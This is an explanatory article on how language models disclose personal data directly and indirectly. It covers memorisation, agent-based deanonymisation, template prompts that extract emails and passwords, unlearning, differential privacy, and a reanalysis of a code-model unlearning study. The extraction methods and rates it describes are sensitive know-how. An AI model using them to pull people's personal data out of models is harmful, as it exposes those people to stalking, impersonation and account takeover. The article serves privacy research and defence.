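# Direct and indirect disclosure of personal data by language models: why asking for one field can reveal others in the same record

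## What direct and indirect disclosure are

A large language model is a program that generates text from statistical patterns in its training text. Some of that training text concerns real people, and some of it should never have been public. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) cites a scan of a web archive from December 2024, a common source of training data, that found about 12,000 working passwords and access keys. Companies also give models personal data during use, so that an assistant can look up a customer or remember a user. When someone asks a model about a person, the output may disclose personal data from either source. The disclosure is direct if the output contains the item requested, and indirect if it contains another sensitive item about the same person that nobody requested. Many papers call disclosure "leakage".

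Take an invented employee, Ilse Marrow, who has one entry in her company's account system:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Name | Ilse Marrow |
| Employer | Corbin Freight |
| Email | ilse.marrow@corbinfreight.example |
| Phone | 555-0142 |
| Address | 9 Tanner Row, Eastwick |
| Password | plum-Kettle-62 |

An entry like this is a record, a set of facts about one person kept together. Each line is an attribute, or field. If someone asks a model for Marrow's password, the password is the target attribute. The model can then produce four kinds of output.

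| Output to a query for the password | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't have that information." | no | no |
| "plum-Kettle-62" | yes | no |
| "Her email is ilse.marrow@corbinfreight.example and her phone number is 555-0142." | no | yes |
| "Log in as ilse.marrow@corbinfreight.example with plum-Kettle-62." | yes | yes |

In the third case the password stays secret, but a stranger now has Marrow's phone number and email address without having asked for either.

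### The formal definitions

Gu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Sensitive Information Leakage in LLMs4Code through Machine Unlearning*, put the distinction into set notation for a study of models that write program code. Let `S` be the set of a person's sensitive attributes, `s_target` the member of `S` that the query asks for, and `O` the set of attributes in the model's output. Then:

- the disclosure is direct if `s_target ∈ O`;
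- the disclosure is indirect if `O` contains at least one member of `S` other than `s_target`.

The published examples are unfinished Python functions about an invented man called Oliver Lee. One function lists his name, birthday, occupation and a few other facts but leaves his address blank. The model fills in an address, which is direct disclosure. Another function leaves his Instagram password blank. The model skips the password but writes out an email address, a phone number, a street address, a website and a short biography, which is indirect disclosure.

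What counts as disclosure depends largely on what `S` includes. Gu and colleagues list account details, usernames, addresses, birthdays, nationality, bank balances, credit cards, income, education, emails, phone numbers, passwords and political views. Names and employers are not on the list, so for Marrow `S` has four members: email, phone, address and password. An output that gives only her employer would not count as disclosure. By contrast, Jeon, Kwon and Koo (2026), who rank personal data by risk in *UnPII*, include names and job titles in their catalogue of personally identifiable information (PII), which they define as any data that can directly or indirectly identify an individual. Gu and colleagues are not quite consistent, since their discussion of indirect leakage mentions professions and affiliations, which their own list leaves out.

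An output can meet both conditions, as the last one in the table above does by containing both the target and the email address. Gu and colleagues nevertheless put every leaking output into a single class (for each model they tested, the two shares add up to one), and the definitions include no rule for classifying outputs that meet both conditions. Two teams could therefore report different shares of indirect disclosure for the same outputs.

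Taken literally, the second condition also counts outputs that disclose nothing. If the person asking includes Marrow's address in the question and the model repeats it, the address is in both `S` and `O`, but nobody has learned anything. Gu and colleagues' evaluators evidently recognized this. They list income as sensitive, but one of their examples of successful protection is an output that repeats a man's income from the prompt and leaves his bank account blank. `O` is therefore best read as containing only attributes that the prompt did not supply. It should also contain only true values. A made-up phone number under the label "phone" may mislead someone, or trouble whoever owns that number, but it does not disclose Marrow's.

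Other papers use "indirect" in several different senses, so figures under that label are not comparable between them. In *CodexLeaks* (Niu, Mirza and colleagues, 2023), an indirect leak exposes someone other than the person in the prompt, as when a prompt about A's phone number produces B's. They tested Codex, the OpenAI model then behind the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and 30 of the 43 leaks they confirmed were indirect. The model was especially likely to output details of people who appeared near the named person in the same file. If a query for Marrow's phone number returned a colleague's, Niu and colleagues would count it as an indirect leak, but Gu and colleagues would not, because their set `S` covers one person. Mireshghallah and Li apply "indirect" both to guesses about someone's attributes and to data that escapes through an AI agent's tools. Jeon and colleagues use it for any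 exposure through a trained model, as opposed to a break-in at a database.

### Inference and identification are different things

A model can also produce a fact about someone that no record contained. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an online comment complaining about a nasty intersection on the writer's way to work, where they always got stuck "waiting for a hook turn". The comment did not name a city, but GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, deduced that the writer came from Melbourne, where drivers commonly make hook turns. Tools that strip personal details from text did not prevent such deductions, because they left in regional slang and similar traces of a writer's background.

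This is inference. Staab and colleagues point out that a model can leak from memory only what was in its training data, but it can draw inferences from any text a user gives it. Deleting every copy of Marrow's record, including whatever the model had retained of it, would therefore stop the model from disclosing her street address, but the model might still work out from her forum posts that she lives in Eastwick. It is harder to tell disclosure from inference in a single output. Marrow's email address follows an obvious pattern, her name at her employer's domain, so a model could produce it without ever having processed the record.

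Identification by combination starts with facts that have no name attached and finds the name, whereas someone who asks for Marrow's password already knows who she is and learns more about her. Latanya Sweeney's classic result is that ZIP code, birth date and gender, each harmless alone, together single out 87% of the US population. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) showed how far language models have automated the work. They took 338 Hacker News users who had linked their own LinkedIn pages, removed names, handles and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, and gave the result to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly named 226 of them, or 67%, and nine in ten of the names it offered were right. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their LinkedIn page are easier to find than most, but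 the agent matched them from scattered public traces, without needing a record that joined each name to the other facts.

### Why the unrequested fields matter

Fields other than the password also matter in Marrow's record. A password is useless without a username, which for many accounts is the email address, so the fourth output in the table is considerably worse than the second. The third output could also do harm, because email and phone are the usual channels for resetting a password. A stranger could use the address to find her. With the employer's name and the phone number as well, a caller could plausibly impersonate Marrow to the company's help desk.

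Mireshghallah and Li describe a similar case in which a detail as trivial as a pet's name could help a thief take over an account. A query to ChatGPT's research tool turned up the name of someone's cat from a comment in a web page's code. Pet names are common answers to the security questions used for account recovery. Their example concerns public web pages, not a leaked record, but the cat's name would be just as useful to a thief if it had come from a user profile. They also list stalking, impersonation and doxxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them) among the harms.

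Jeon and colleagues reviewed major data breaches and concluded that severe risks often come from combinations of exposed fields. The hotel company Marriott exposed contact details of 5.2 million people alongside their employers, genders and birth dates. The credit bureau Equifax exposed names, birth dates, social security numbers and addresses from the records of more than 140 million US consumers. Jeon and colleagues also built a risk index between 0 and 1, which combines each exposed field's scores on seven factors, such as how well the field identifies a person and how hard it is to change after exposure. Across 1,000 simulated exposures of between one and ten fields, the index came close to 1 once five or more fields were exposed. Part of that rise comes from the formula, which adds 0.175 for every exposed field, whatever it is, before the final scaling. The index is therefore best read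 as a considered judgement about how risk accumulates, and the breaches are better evidence that it does.

### Where a record can be held

Unless it guesses, a model can output Marrow's phone number only if the number reaches it through its weights or its context. The weights are the billions of numerical settings that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. The context is all the text the model processes to produce a particular answer. Besides the user's question, it may include the operator's instructions, documents that a search system has fetched, or saved notes about the user. Providers store these notes to personalise replies, and *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) uses them as one of its test cases. The definitions of direct and indirect disclosure are the same for both routes. An operator can remove a record from the context by no longer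 supplying it, but nobody can delete it from the weights as they would delete a line from a file.

A model has memorised a record when its weights store the text in a way that lets the model reproduce it. A common test is to give the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues word for word. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveys the variants of memorisation and the conditions that favour them. Larger models memorise more, and repetition in the training data greatly increases memorisation. In one experiment the survey describes, models trained on data with the duplicates left in produced ten times as much memorised text as models trained on cleaned data. A record that occurs once in a huge web crawl is therefore unlikely to be memorised. Mireshghallah and Li consider word-for-word recall of such text an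 overrated threat and worry more about fine-tuning, the later rounds of training in which a model passes many times over a small and often private collection.

A model might fail to reproduce Marrow's entry word for word and still give the right phone number when somebody asks for it. *FictionalQA* (2025) separates verbatim memorisation from factual memorisation, in which a model can answer questions about facts that appeared only within documents in its training data. In *Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy*, researchers fine-tuned models on invented biographies containing PII, and models with better verbatim recall did not necessarily leak more in conversation. Testing whether a model can recite a record is therefore a weak substitute for asking it questions about the record.

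### Unlearning

Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their data erased, but a record that a model has memorised is hard to remove. Retraining the model from scratch without the record is certain to work, but is very expensive for a large model. Machine unlearning is an attempt to get nearly the same result more cheaply by adjusting the existing model. The data to be removed form the forget set, and the data on which the model's behaviour should stay the same form the retain set. The retain set need not contain personal data. Gu and colleagues used ordinary programming tasks for theirs, and found that after unlearning, indirect disclosures made up a larger share of the remaining leaks.

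The standard of success is a model trained from scratch without the forget set. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this standard is narrower than the word "unlearning" suggests, because it requires removing only what the model learned solely because the forget set was in its training data. For example, a model that recognises shapes will still recognise circles after two circles are removed from its training data, because plenty of others remain. The paper would call this kind of removal "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour, though most of the literature uses "unlearning" for both.

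If Marrow's phone number also appears on a staff page outside the forget set, a retrained model may well have learned it from there. In that case, an unlearned model that still gives the number has met the standard. Likewise, someone who puts only the password line of a record into the forget set has asked, perhaps without noticing, for a model that may still give out the email, phone number and address in that record.

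## How a model learns a record as a linked whole

A language model learns Marrow's record by predicting it one piece at a time. Software splits the training text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given all the tokens before it. Training then adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text, which *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) writes as a chain:

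`P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)`

Here `wᵢ` is the i-th token and the vertical bar means "given". Training minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of this product.

### The chain for one record

Grouped by field, the chain for Marrow's entry has six factors:

`P(record) = P(name)`
`× P(employer | name)`
`× P(email | name, employer)`
`× P(phone | name, employer, email)`
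`× P(address | name, employer, email, phone)`
`× P(password | name, employer, email, phone, address)`

Each factor also covers the label in front of the value, such as "Phone:". The labels and their order form a template. If Corbin Freight has thousands of account entries in the same layout, the model learns the template from all of them but learns Marrow's phone number only from her own entry.

The last four digits of that number could be any of 10,000 combinations. A model that has learned only the template gives the right one a probability of about 1 in 10,000, which adds 9.2 to the loss. If many passes over the entry raise the probability to 0.9, the digits add only 0.1. The loss depends on this probability, not on which earlier text the model used to predict the digits, so the weights may come to link the number to Marrow's name, to the email address just before it, or to both together.

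Language models learn general patterns before they learn facts about particular people. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on invented biographies and tracked how well they predicted each personal detail. The models soon learned which values were common overall. Their performance then plateaued for a long time before they began to link particular values to particular people. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. A partly trained model can therefore fill in a record with values of the right type that belong to somebody else or to nobody.

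When a trained model generates text, each token it outputs becomes part of the context for the next one. Suppose, for illustration, that training has raised every factor after the name to 0.9. Someone types Marrow's name in the style of an account entry, hoping to get the password. If the model reproduces the entry from the top, it must first output the employer, email, phone and address, and the probability that it gets all four right is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If the output then reaches its length limit, or a filter blocks the password, the disclosure is purely indirect.

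A model can also skip the requested field and continue the record, as the code model did with Oliver Lee's Instagram password. Suppose the prompt ends at the label "Phone:" and the model writes "withheld", perhaps because later training discourages it from giving out phone numbers. The next label in the template is still "Address:", and the factor for the address changes from `P(address | name, employer, email, phone)` to `P(address | name, employer, email, "withheld")`. Three of the four earlier fields remain in the context. If the weights link the address mainly to the name, the address's probability will hardly fall. If they link it mainly to the phone number, the probability may fall sharply.

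### An experiment with 100,000 invented people

The links a model forms depend heavily on how its training data present each person. The clearest evidence comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023). Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people with unique names and six attributes each: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They drew the values randomly and independently, except that the employer determined the work city. In the simplest dataset, each person had one biography of six sentences, always in the same order, with the full name only at the start. They trained a model with 124 million parameters (weights) from scratch on these biographies, going through the full set about 540 times.

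Allen-Zhu and Li used linear probes to find out where the model held each fact. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from the numbers inside the model at one point in the text. If its predictions are accurate, the information is present at that point in an easily accessible form. They froze the trained model, apart from a small adjustment to its input layer, and placed probes just before each of the six attributes.

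When the model was trained on one biography per person, with the facts in a fixed order, the probes' accuracy in predicting the employer stayed at about 2% through the name, birth date, birth city and university. Always guessing the most common employer would have done about as well. Accuracy jumped to almost 100% at the token just before the employer. The model had memorised the biography, but the name alone was not enough to retrieve the employer. Allen-Zhu and Li describe the model's logic as flawed because it derives the employer from a combination of earlier details, such as the birthday and university.

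The probes for the work city did no better than guessing just before the major, but they identified the city 69% of the time just before the employer, when the text had not yet named the employer or the city. When the model was about to output the employer, the matching city was already largely available.

Allen-Zhu and Li then varied the biographies by rewording the sentences, shuffling their order, or both. After the main training, they fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about half of the people, then tested it on questions about the other half, counting only exact answers as correct.

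| Biographies per person | Probe accuracy for the employer before any attribute appears | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One, fixed order | about 2% | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 5.5% | 41% |
| One wording, five shuffled orders | 97.0% | 70% |
| Five wordings, shuffled | 99.9% | 96.6% |

In the last case the probes could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before any of them appeared in the text. Training length was the same throughout, so the improvement came from variety, not extra exposure. A larger model did not make up for a lack of variety. One more than five times larger, trained for 1,350 passes on the single biographies, still failed to answer questions about people outside the fine-tuning half. The only partial success with single biographies was on the birth date (33%), the attribute that always came directly after the name.

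In a further experiment to isolate the effect of order, Allen-Zhu and Li grouped the sentences into three pairs and shuffled the pairs, but kept the order within each pair fixed. The birth date came before the birth city, the university before the major, and the employer before the work city. The probes identified the second member of a pair much more accurately once the first had appeared in the text. Birth dates and birth cities were random and therefore unrelated in this data, so the model had linked them only because the date always preceded the city. Giving each person five such biographies weakened this dependence but did not remove it.

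A model can learn to answer questions about people described only once if it also trains on varied biographies of other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added five varied biographies for each of another 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities. They left the original group's single biographies unchanged and fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities alone. Accuracy on questions about the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the extra biographies had to resemble the originals. Mixing questions and answers into the main training from the beginning also helped. A model trained this way on single fixed-order biographies correctly answered 86.6% of questions about people whose questions were left out of training.

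### Two routes to an unrequested field

Allen-Zhu and Li wanted to make models better at answering factual questions and did not measure privacy leakage, but their results suggest two ways a model could disclose a field nobody requested.

One way a model can link the fields of a record is by learning to predict each field from the one before it. If Marrow's details occur only in one fixed record, the model may produce her phone number mainly after her email address, and her street address mainly after her phone number. A stranger with only her name might get nothing, while someone who already has the first half of the record could get the rest. When the model outputs one correct field, that field also becomes the cue for the next, so a request for one field is more likely to reveal the fields after it than those before it.

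In the other route, the model links the name directly to every field. Suppose Marrow's details also appear on a staff page, in a conference programme and in her forum signature, each time in a different order. A model could then disclose her phone number from her name alone, without first reproducing any other field. The celebrity result suggests that this can happen even to someone with a single record, provided that enough other people have varied ones.

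However, a model does not necessarily disclose every field it can recall. Drawing on earlier studies of how models recall facts, Zucchet and colleagues describe the process in three steps. An early layer combines the parts of a name, middle layers act like a lookup table to retrieve facts about that person, and a late layer selects the fact that fits the type of attribute the text requires. A model asked for Marrow's password should therefore select the password, even if her phone number is just as accessible. To output the phone number, the model has to reach a point in the text where a phone number belongs. A template leads to such points because each completed or skipped line is followed by another label.

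Allen-Zhu and Li recommend that developers rewrite rare but important training data in several ways so that models can retrieve it later. If the data still contains personal records, rewriting it this way would also make those records easier to extract by name.

### Real email addresses and larger models

Huang, Shao and Chang (2022) had earlier separated these two abilities in tests on real data, calling them memorisation and association in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* In their narrower sense of memorisation, a model has memorised an item if some passage from the training data can prompt it to output the item. It can associate the item with its owner if someone without access to the training data can get the item with their own prompt, usually one that contains the owner's name.

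Huang and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a family of openly available models whose training data include emails from the energy company Enron, on 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses. Given the 200 tokens that preceded each address in the training data, the largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters, completed 8.80% of the addresses correctly. They also tried four prompts that included the person's name but not the preceding text. The best produced 40 correct addresses (1.24%), and the other three produced at most one each. The best prompt was identical to one that produced none, except that it opened with a line marking a forwarded message and the word "From:". Huang and colleagues concluded that the model was mostly continuing memorised sequences and only weakly associated names with addresses.

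A template can elicit fields even when the prompt contains no name. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports giving the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J an email header with every line left blank. Over 5,000 attempts, the model output an average of 374 different addresses that occur in the Enron emails. In *Leaking LoRa*, Marinelli and Eckhoff (2025) recovered 37 of 200 passwords from a model deliberately overtrained on customer-service text in which every password followed the words "My credential is". Neither test looked for other fields belonging to the same person, so both measure the effect of a template rather than the links within a record.

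Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran the best test of the links between fields in a larger model, in *Hubble*. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on ordinary web text and inserted invented biographies between 1 and 256 times, choosing at random which biography got how many copies. Each biography listed a nationality, birthplace, university, birth date, email address, occupation and a long random identifier, in that order. When the prompt contained the biography up to the missing field, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens supplied the field almost every time for biographies inserted only 16 times. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only the name.

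The results for the random identifier fit the field-to-field route. The models could output it after the rest of the biography, but when given only the name, they wrote a generic sentence about the person instead. Like a password, such an identifier can't be guessed from anything else about the person. Wei and colleagues also tried prompts that gave only the name and nationality and then jumped ahead to a later field, which is close to the case of a skipped line. Skipping fields evidently made recall harder, since accuracy generally fell the further along the biography the requested field stood, but email addresses remained easy to recover.

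To test the other route, Wei and colleagues replaced the identical copies with different paraphrases. With many copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases answered more name-only prompts correctly than the one trained on exact duplicates. It did slightly worse when the prompt supplied the rest of the record. Both differences are what we would expect from Allen-Zhu and Li's results. The smaller model trained on paraphrases could not generate the personal details at all, so recalling them from a name alone seems to require a large enough model as well as varied training text.

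Models recover far less from real web pages than from these biographies, which were planted and repeated. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a 20-billion-parameter model correctly predicted about 3% of email addresses and 1% of phone numbers. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected names, email addresses and phone numbers from web text in 32 languages and tested models with up to 13 billion parameters. Prompts based on the owner's identity recovered 0.06% of the email addresses and less than 0.01% of the phone numbers from the largest model. Prompts containing the 100 tokens that preceded each item in training recovered 1.08% and 0.23%, though Luo and colleagues attribute most of these successes to clues in the prompt. These low rates fit Mireshghallah and Li's view that fine-tuning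 on private data is the greater worry.

### Weakening the links before and during training

Removing duplicates is the simplest remedy, but memorisation depends on how often a record occurs relative to the rest of the training data. Wei and colleagues found that, with the same number of copies, a model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised texts less strongly than one trained on 100 billion. They also found that a model shown the inserted texts only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end, while one shown them in the last quarter memorised more than usual.

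The two routes limit what deduplication can do. Software that removes identical passages will delete the second copy of Marrow's account entry but not the staff page or the forum signature, and it is varied mentions like these that tie her details to her name. Repetition also predicts individual cases poorly. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), it explained less than 24% of the variation in which personal details a fine-tuned model had memorised and would reveal.

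Redaction removes the details themselves. A program searches the training text for details such as names and phone numbers, then deletes them or replaces them with a neutral marker. A model cannot memorise a phone number that was never in its training data, so redaction fully protects every field it catches. The fields it misses are still linked to each other. If the program recognises Marrow's phone number and address but not her password, "plum-Kettle-62", which doesn't look like a standard type of data, the last factor in the chain becomes `P(password | name, employer, email, [phone], [address])`, and training can raise that probability too. Redacting only her name would keep the model from linking it to the password, but the email address would still appear next to the password. Huang and colleagues suggest also removing long recurring patterns, such as the forwarded-message line that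 made their best prompt work.

Differential privacy does not require anyone to recognise the sensitive parts. It is a mathematical limit on how much any one unit of data can affect the result of training. Let `M` be the training procedure, and let `D₁` and `D₂` be two datasets that differ only in one unit. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set `Y` of possible results,

`Pr[M(D₁) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ Y] + δ`

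The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the closer the two probabilities must be. δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) uses a stricter version without δ. In practice, developers limit how much each unit can influence each weight update, then add random noise.

The strength of a differential privacy guarantee depends on the unit it protects. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, distinguishes protection for a single example from protection for a user, where the two datasets being compared differ in everything that came from one person. Suppose the unit is everything about Marrow, and ε is 2. If a model trained without any of her data would output her phone number by chance once in 10,000 attempts, a model trained with it would do so at most about seven times in 10,000, since e² is roughly 7.4.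 The same multiplier limits how much more often the model can output her address, her email or any combination of these fields, so the guarantee also covers the links between them.

If the unit is a single passage and five passages contain her number, removing all five takes five steps, each of which can multiply the probability by e². The combined factor can reach e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is enough to turn one chance in 10,000 into a certainty. The model may still not disclose her number, but the guarantee no longer limits the probability that it will. Protection by passage is therefore weakest for people with many varied mentions, whose details are also the easiest to retrieve by name.

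*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest published example, a Google model with 1 billion parameters that underwent its entire main training with ε at most 2. The guarantee protects passages of 1,024 tokens and treats repeated passages as separate units, although the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. Sinha and colleagues gave the model the beginnings of about a million training passages and found that it never continued one word for word or nearly so. That is a strong result for recitation, but they did not ask the model for facts about people. The protection also came with a considerable loss of accuracy. VaultGemma scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, against 40% for a newer Google model of the same size trained without this protection.

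Protecting smaller units of text leaves more personal data exposed. *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites an experiment in which models still leaked about 3% of personal-data sequences when protection applied to single sentences. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) instead uses whole Wikipedia documents as units, to represent settings in which each document belongs to a different person. Marrow's data would fit that setting only if someone had first gathered every mention of her into one document.

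Even protecting each user's data may not protect the person a text describes. If a clerk in the personnel department typed Marrow's entry, a system that assigns each text to its author would count the entry as the clerk's data. Protecting Marrow means assigning the entry to her as well. A text may then have many owners, since a single email can concern a dozen people. *It's My Data Too* (2025) defines protection for such shared texts, and its definition requires the developer to limit how many texts involve any one person. Finding the largest collection of texts within that limit is easy if each text belongs to one person, but computationally intractable in general when texts have several owners. For a web crawl, the developer would first need a list of the people each page describes, and nobody has one.

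Models with the same privacy guarantee can differ drastically in how much private information they reveal. In *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025), researchers found this by fine-tuning the same model on the same data with the same ε and δ, changing only technical settings such as those that control the pace of training. The settings that made a model more useful often made it leak more.

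## The code-model experiment that separated the two kinds

Most of the experiments in the previous section scored only whether a model produced the item the prompt asked for. Gu and colleagues also recorded what else the output contained. Code models suit this because programs often list a person's details one per line, much like Marrow's account entry. The first version of the study, from February 2025, covered three models with 7 billion parameters each. A later version covers eight models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 34 billion parameters.

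### From résumés to unfinished functions

GPT-4 wrote 500 résumés of invented people for the study. Each résumé came with ten queries about sensitive attributes, which makes 5,000 queries in all. Code models are better at continuing a program than at answering a question, so the team turned every query into an unfinished function. A query for Marrow's phone number might become something like this:

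```python
def print_phone_number():
    full_name = 'Ilse Marrow'
    employer = 'Corbin Freight'
    email = 'ilse.marrow@corbinfreight.example'
    phone_number = ''
```

The blank last line marks the target attribute, and the model has to write what follows. Marrow's street address and password are not in the prompt, so an output containing either would be an indirect disclosure.

The published example prompts supply between three and eight details about the person, so the questioner is like someone who already has part of the record and wants the rest. If a model has learned each field mainly from the fields before it, these details make disclosure more likely. The results therefore don't show how often the same models would disclose a field to someone who had only a name.

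Gu and colleagues used 4,500 queries for unlearning and the other 500 for testing. They compared three unlearning methods. Gradient ascent (GA) reverses the usual training step, adjusting the weights to make the text in the forget set less probable. This can damage the model's other abilities, so the other two methods also use the retain set of ordinary programming tasks. GA+GD combines gradient ascent with normal training on those tasks, while GA+KL penalises the model for departing from its original predictions on them.

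Five people then judged which outputs leaked sensitive information. Gu and colleagues concede that such judgements are partly subjective, but they considered automatic tools too crude for generated code. Some of their leak rates, such as 23.3%, do not equal a whole number of the 500 outputs, so they are presumably averages over several raters.

The team also checked that the models could still program. CodeLlama-7B scored 69.3 on the code-generation test before unlearning and between 66.0 and 68.8 afterwards, depending on the method. CodeQwen-7B fell from 71.1 to between 65.0 and 69.8.

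### A skipped password

The function about Oliver Lee's Instagram password is the study's one published example of indirect disclosure. The prompt also gives his name, gender, nationality, birthday, degree, occupation and political party. In place of the password, the model added five lines:

| Field the model added | Value |
|---|---|
| Email | oliverlee@gmail.com |
| Phone | +1 123-456-7890 |
| Address | 123 Main St, Anytown USA |
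| Website | https://www.oliverlee.com |
| Biography | a sentence about being a software developer who loves to code |

Every variable in the prompt except the first begins with `user_`, as do all five that the model added. The model evidently treated the function as an incomplete user profile and added the kinds of fields that profiles usually contain, as with the skipped line in the previous section.

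Three of the researchers also sorted the outputs that protected privacy after unlearning into nine forms. The shares below are theirs, and the examples apply each form to a query for Marrow's password.

| What the model did | Invented example | Share of protected outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Used a variable name as a placeholder | `print('password')` | 17.23% |
| Returned the variable | `return password` | 15.02% |
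| Repeated known information | `employer = 'Corbin Freight'` | 12.52% |
| Used symbols | `print('Password: ****')` | 11.48% |
| Built an answer from known information | "Ilse Marrow logs in at Corbin Freight." | 10.81% |
| Left the value blank | `print('Password: ')` | 10.50% |
| Skipped the field | prints her name and employer only | 8.65% |
| Expressed uncertainty | "Her password is unknown." | 7.55% |
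| Explained the field | "This function prints a password." | 6.24% |

Gu and colleagues interpret some of these outputs as awareness that a field is sensitive. Many of them have a simpler explanation, which is that returning the variable is the usual way to finish such a function. A competent programmer who had never heard of Marrow would write the same line.

This table lists skipping the field as a form of protection, but the output about Oliver Lee also skipped the field. The only difference is that the model then added details that were not in the prompt. Training a model to avoid the requested field could therefore lead to either protection or indirect disclosure, depending on what the model generates next.

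### Leak rates and shares of leaks

Before unlearning, raters found sensitive information in the outputs for 32.7% of test queries to CodeLlama-34B and 23.2% of those to AIXCoder-7B. Unlearning reduced these leak rates to 5.0% and 10.4%. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, unlearning was least effective on AIXCoder-7B. The leak rates of CodeLlama-7B and CodeQwen-7B both fell to about 5% with the best method.

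At the same time, GA+KL raised the indirect share of leaks from 0.51 to 0.62 for AIXCoder and from 0.55 to 0.70 for CodeQwen-14B. Across the three 7-billion-parameter models and three methods, the indirect share rose after unlearning in all nine comparisons. Gu and colleagues describe this as an unintended consequence of unlearning, an "increased tendency to output information associated with the query".

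That conclusion does not follow from the shares. Suppose a model leaks in 100 outputs, 50 of them indirect, and after unlearning it leaks in 10 outputs, 7 of them indirect. The indirect share has risen from 50% to 70%, while the number of indirect disclosures has fallen from 50 to 7. To find out whether a model discloses unrequested fields more often, we have to multiply:

`indirect disclosures per query = leak rate × indirect share`

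The last two columns of this table are the products of the paper's published leak rates and shares, rounded to one decimal place. These products do not appear in the paper.

| Model and method | Leak rate | Indirect share | Direct, % of queries | Indirect, % of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXCoder-7B, before | 23.2% | 0.51 | 11.4 | 11.8 |
| GA+GD | 13.1% | 0.58 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| GA+KL | 10.4% | 0.62 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
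| CodeLlama-7B, before | 28.6% | 0.44 | 16.0 | 12.6 |
| GA | 6.8% | 0.52 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| GA+GD | 5.6% | 0.65 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| GA+KL | 7.6% | 0.61 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| CodeQwen-7B, before | 23.3% | 0.52 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| GA | 7.2% | 0.56 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| GA+GD | 5.1% | 0.63 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| GA+KL | 5.0% | 0.67 | 1.7 | 3.4 |

Unlearning reduced indirect disclosure in every row. For CodeLlama-34B, the same calculation gives a fall from about 15.4% of queries to 3.3%, while direct disclosure fell from about 17.3% to 1.7%. Unlearning reduced direct disclosure more than indirect disclosure.

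Indirect disclosure would rise in absolute terms only if the growth in the indirect share outweighed the fall in the leak rate. For AIXCoder, the leak rate would have had to stay above 82% of its original level (0.51 divided by 0.62), but it fell to 45%. For CodeQwen-14B the threshold is 79%, so indirect disclosure rose only if unlearning cut that model's leak rate by about a fifth or less, a much smaller cut than for any of the models above.

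These figures might be misleading because raters put every leak into a single class, even if it met both definitions. If they filed an output containing both Marrow's password and her address under "direct", the table would understate indirect disclosure, possibly by more after unlearning than before.

Even so, indirect disclosure almost certainly fell. Raters judged that every output they called indirect contained an unrequested field, so the true indirect rate for AIXCoder before unlearning was at least 11.8%. After GA+KL, it was at most 10.4%, the total leak rate. The same reasoning applies to CodeLlama-34B (at least 15.4% before, at most 5.0% after) and to every row of the table except AIXCoder with GA+GD, where the maximum of 13.1% after unlearning is slightly above the 11.8% minimum before it.

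Mixed outputs could, however, account for some of the change in shares. If unlearning removes the password from an output but leaves the address, the output counts as indirect instead of direct. The indirect share then rises, even though the only change is that the model no longer discloses Marrow's password. Counting each disclosed field separately would have avoided this problem, because it would have shown that the password was gone and the address remained.

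The shares after unlearning also depend on very few outputs. CodeQwen-7B's leak rate after GA+KL was 5.0%, or 25 leaks in 500 queries, and about 17 of those were indirect. If raters had put four of the 17 in the other class, the share would have been 0.52, the same as before unlearning. The shift is probably real, because all nine comparisons show it in the same direction, but they are not independent, because all three methods start from the same model and use the same test queries. The evidence is much stronger for the fall in the number of indirect disclosures than for the change in their share.

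Gu and colleagues also break leakage down by type of field. They judged that GA+GD worked most consistently across types, while GA+KL was weaker on addresses and passwords, which depend more on context. For CodeQwen, leakage of bank balances fell from 2.86% to 0.45% with GA+GD and to 0.4% with GA+KL. A field-by-field rate comes closer to what matters to the person concerned, but it can't show how indirect disclosure changed unless it also separates requested from unrequested fields. Otherwise, an exposed email address counts the same whether the query asked for it or for a password.

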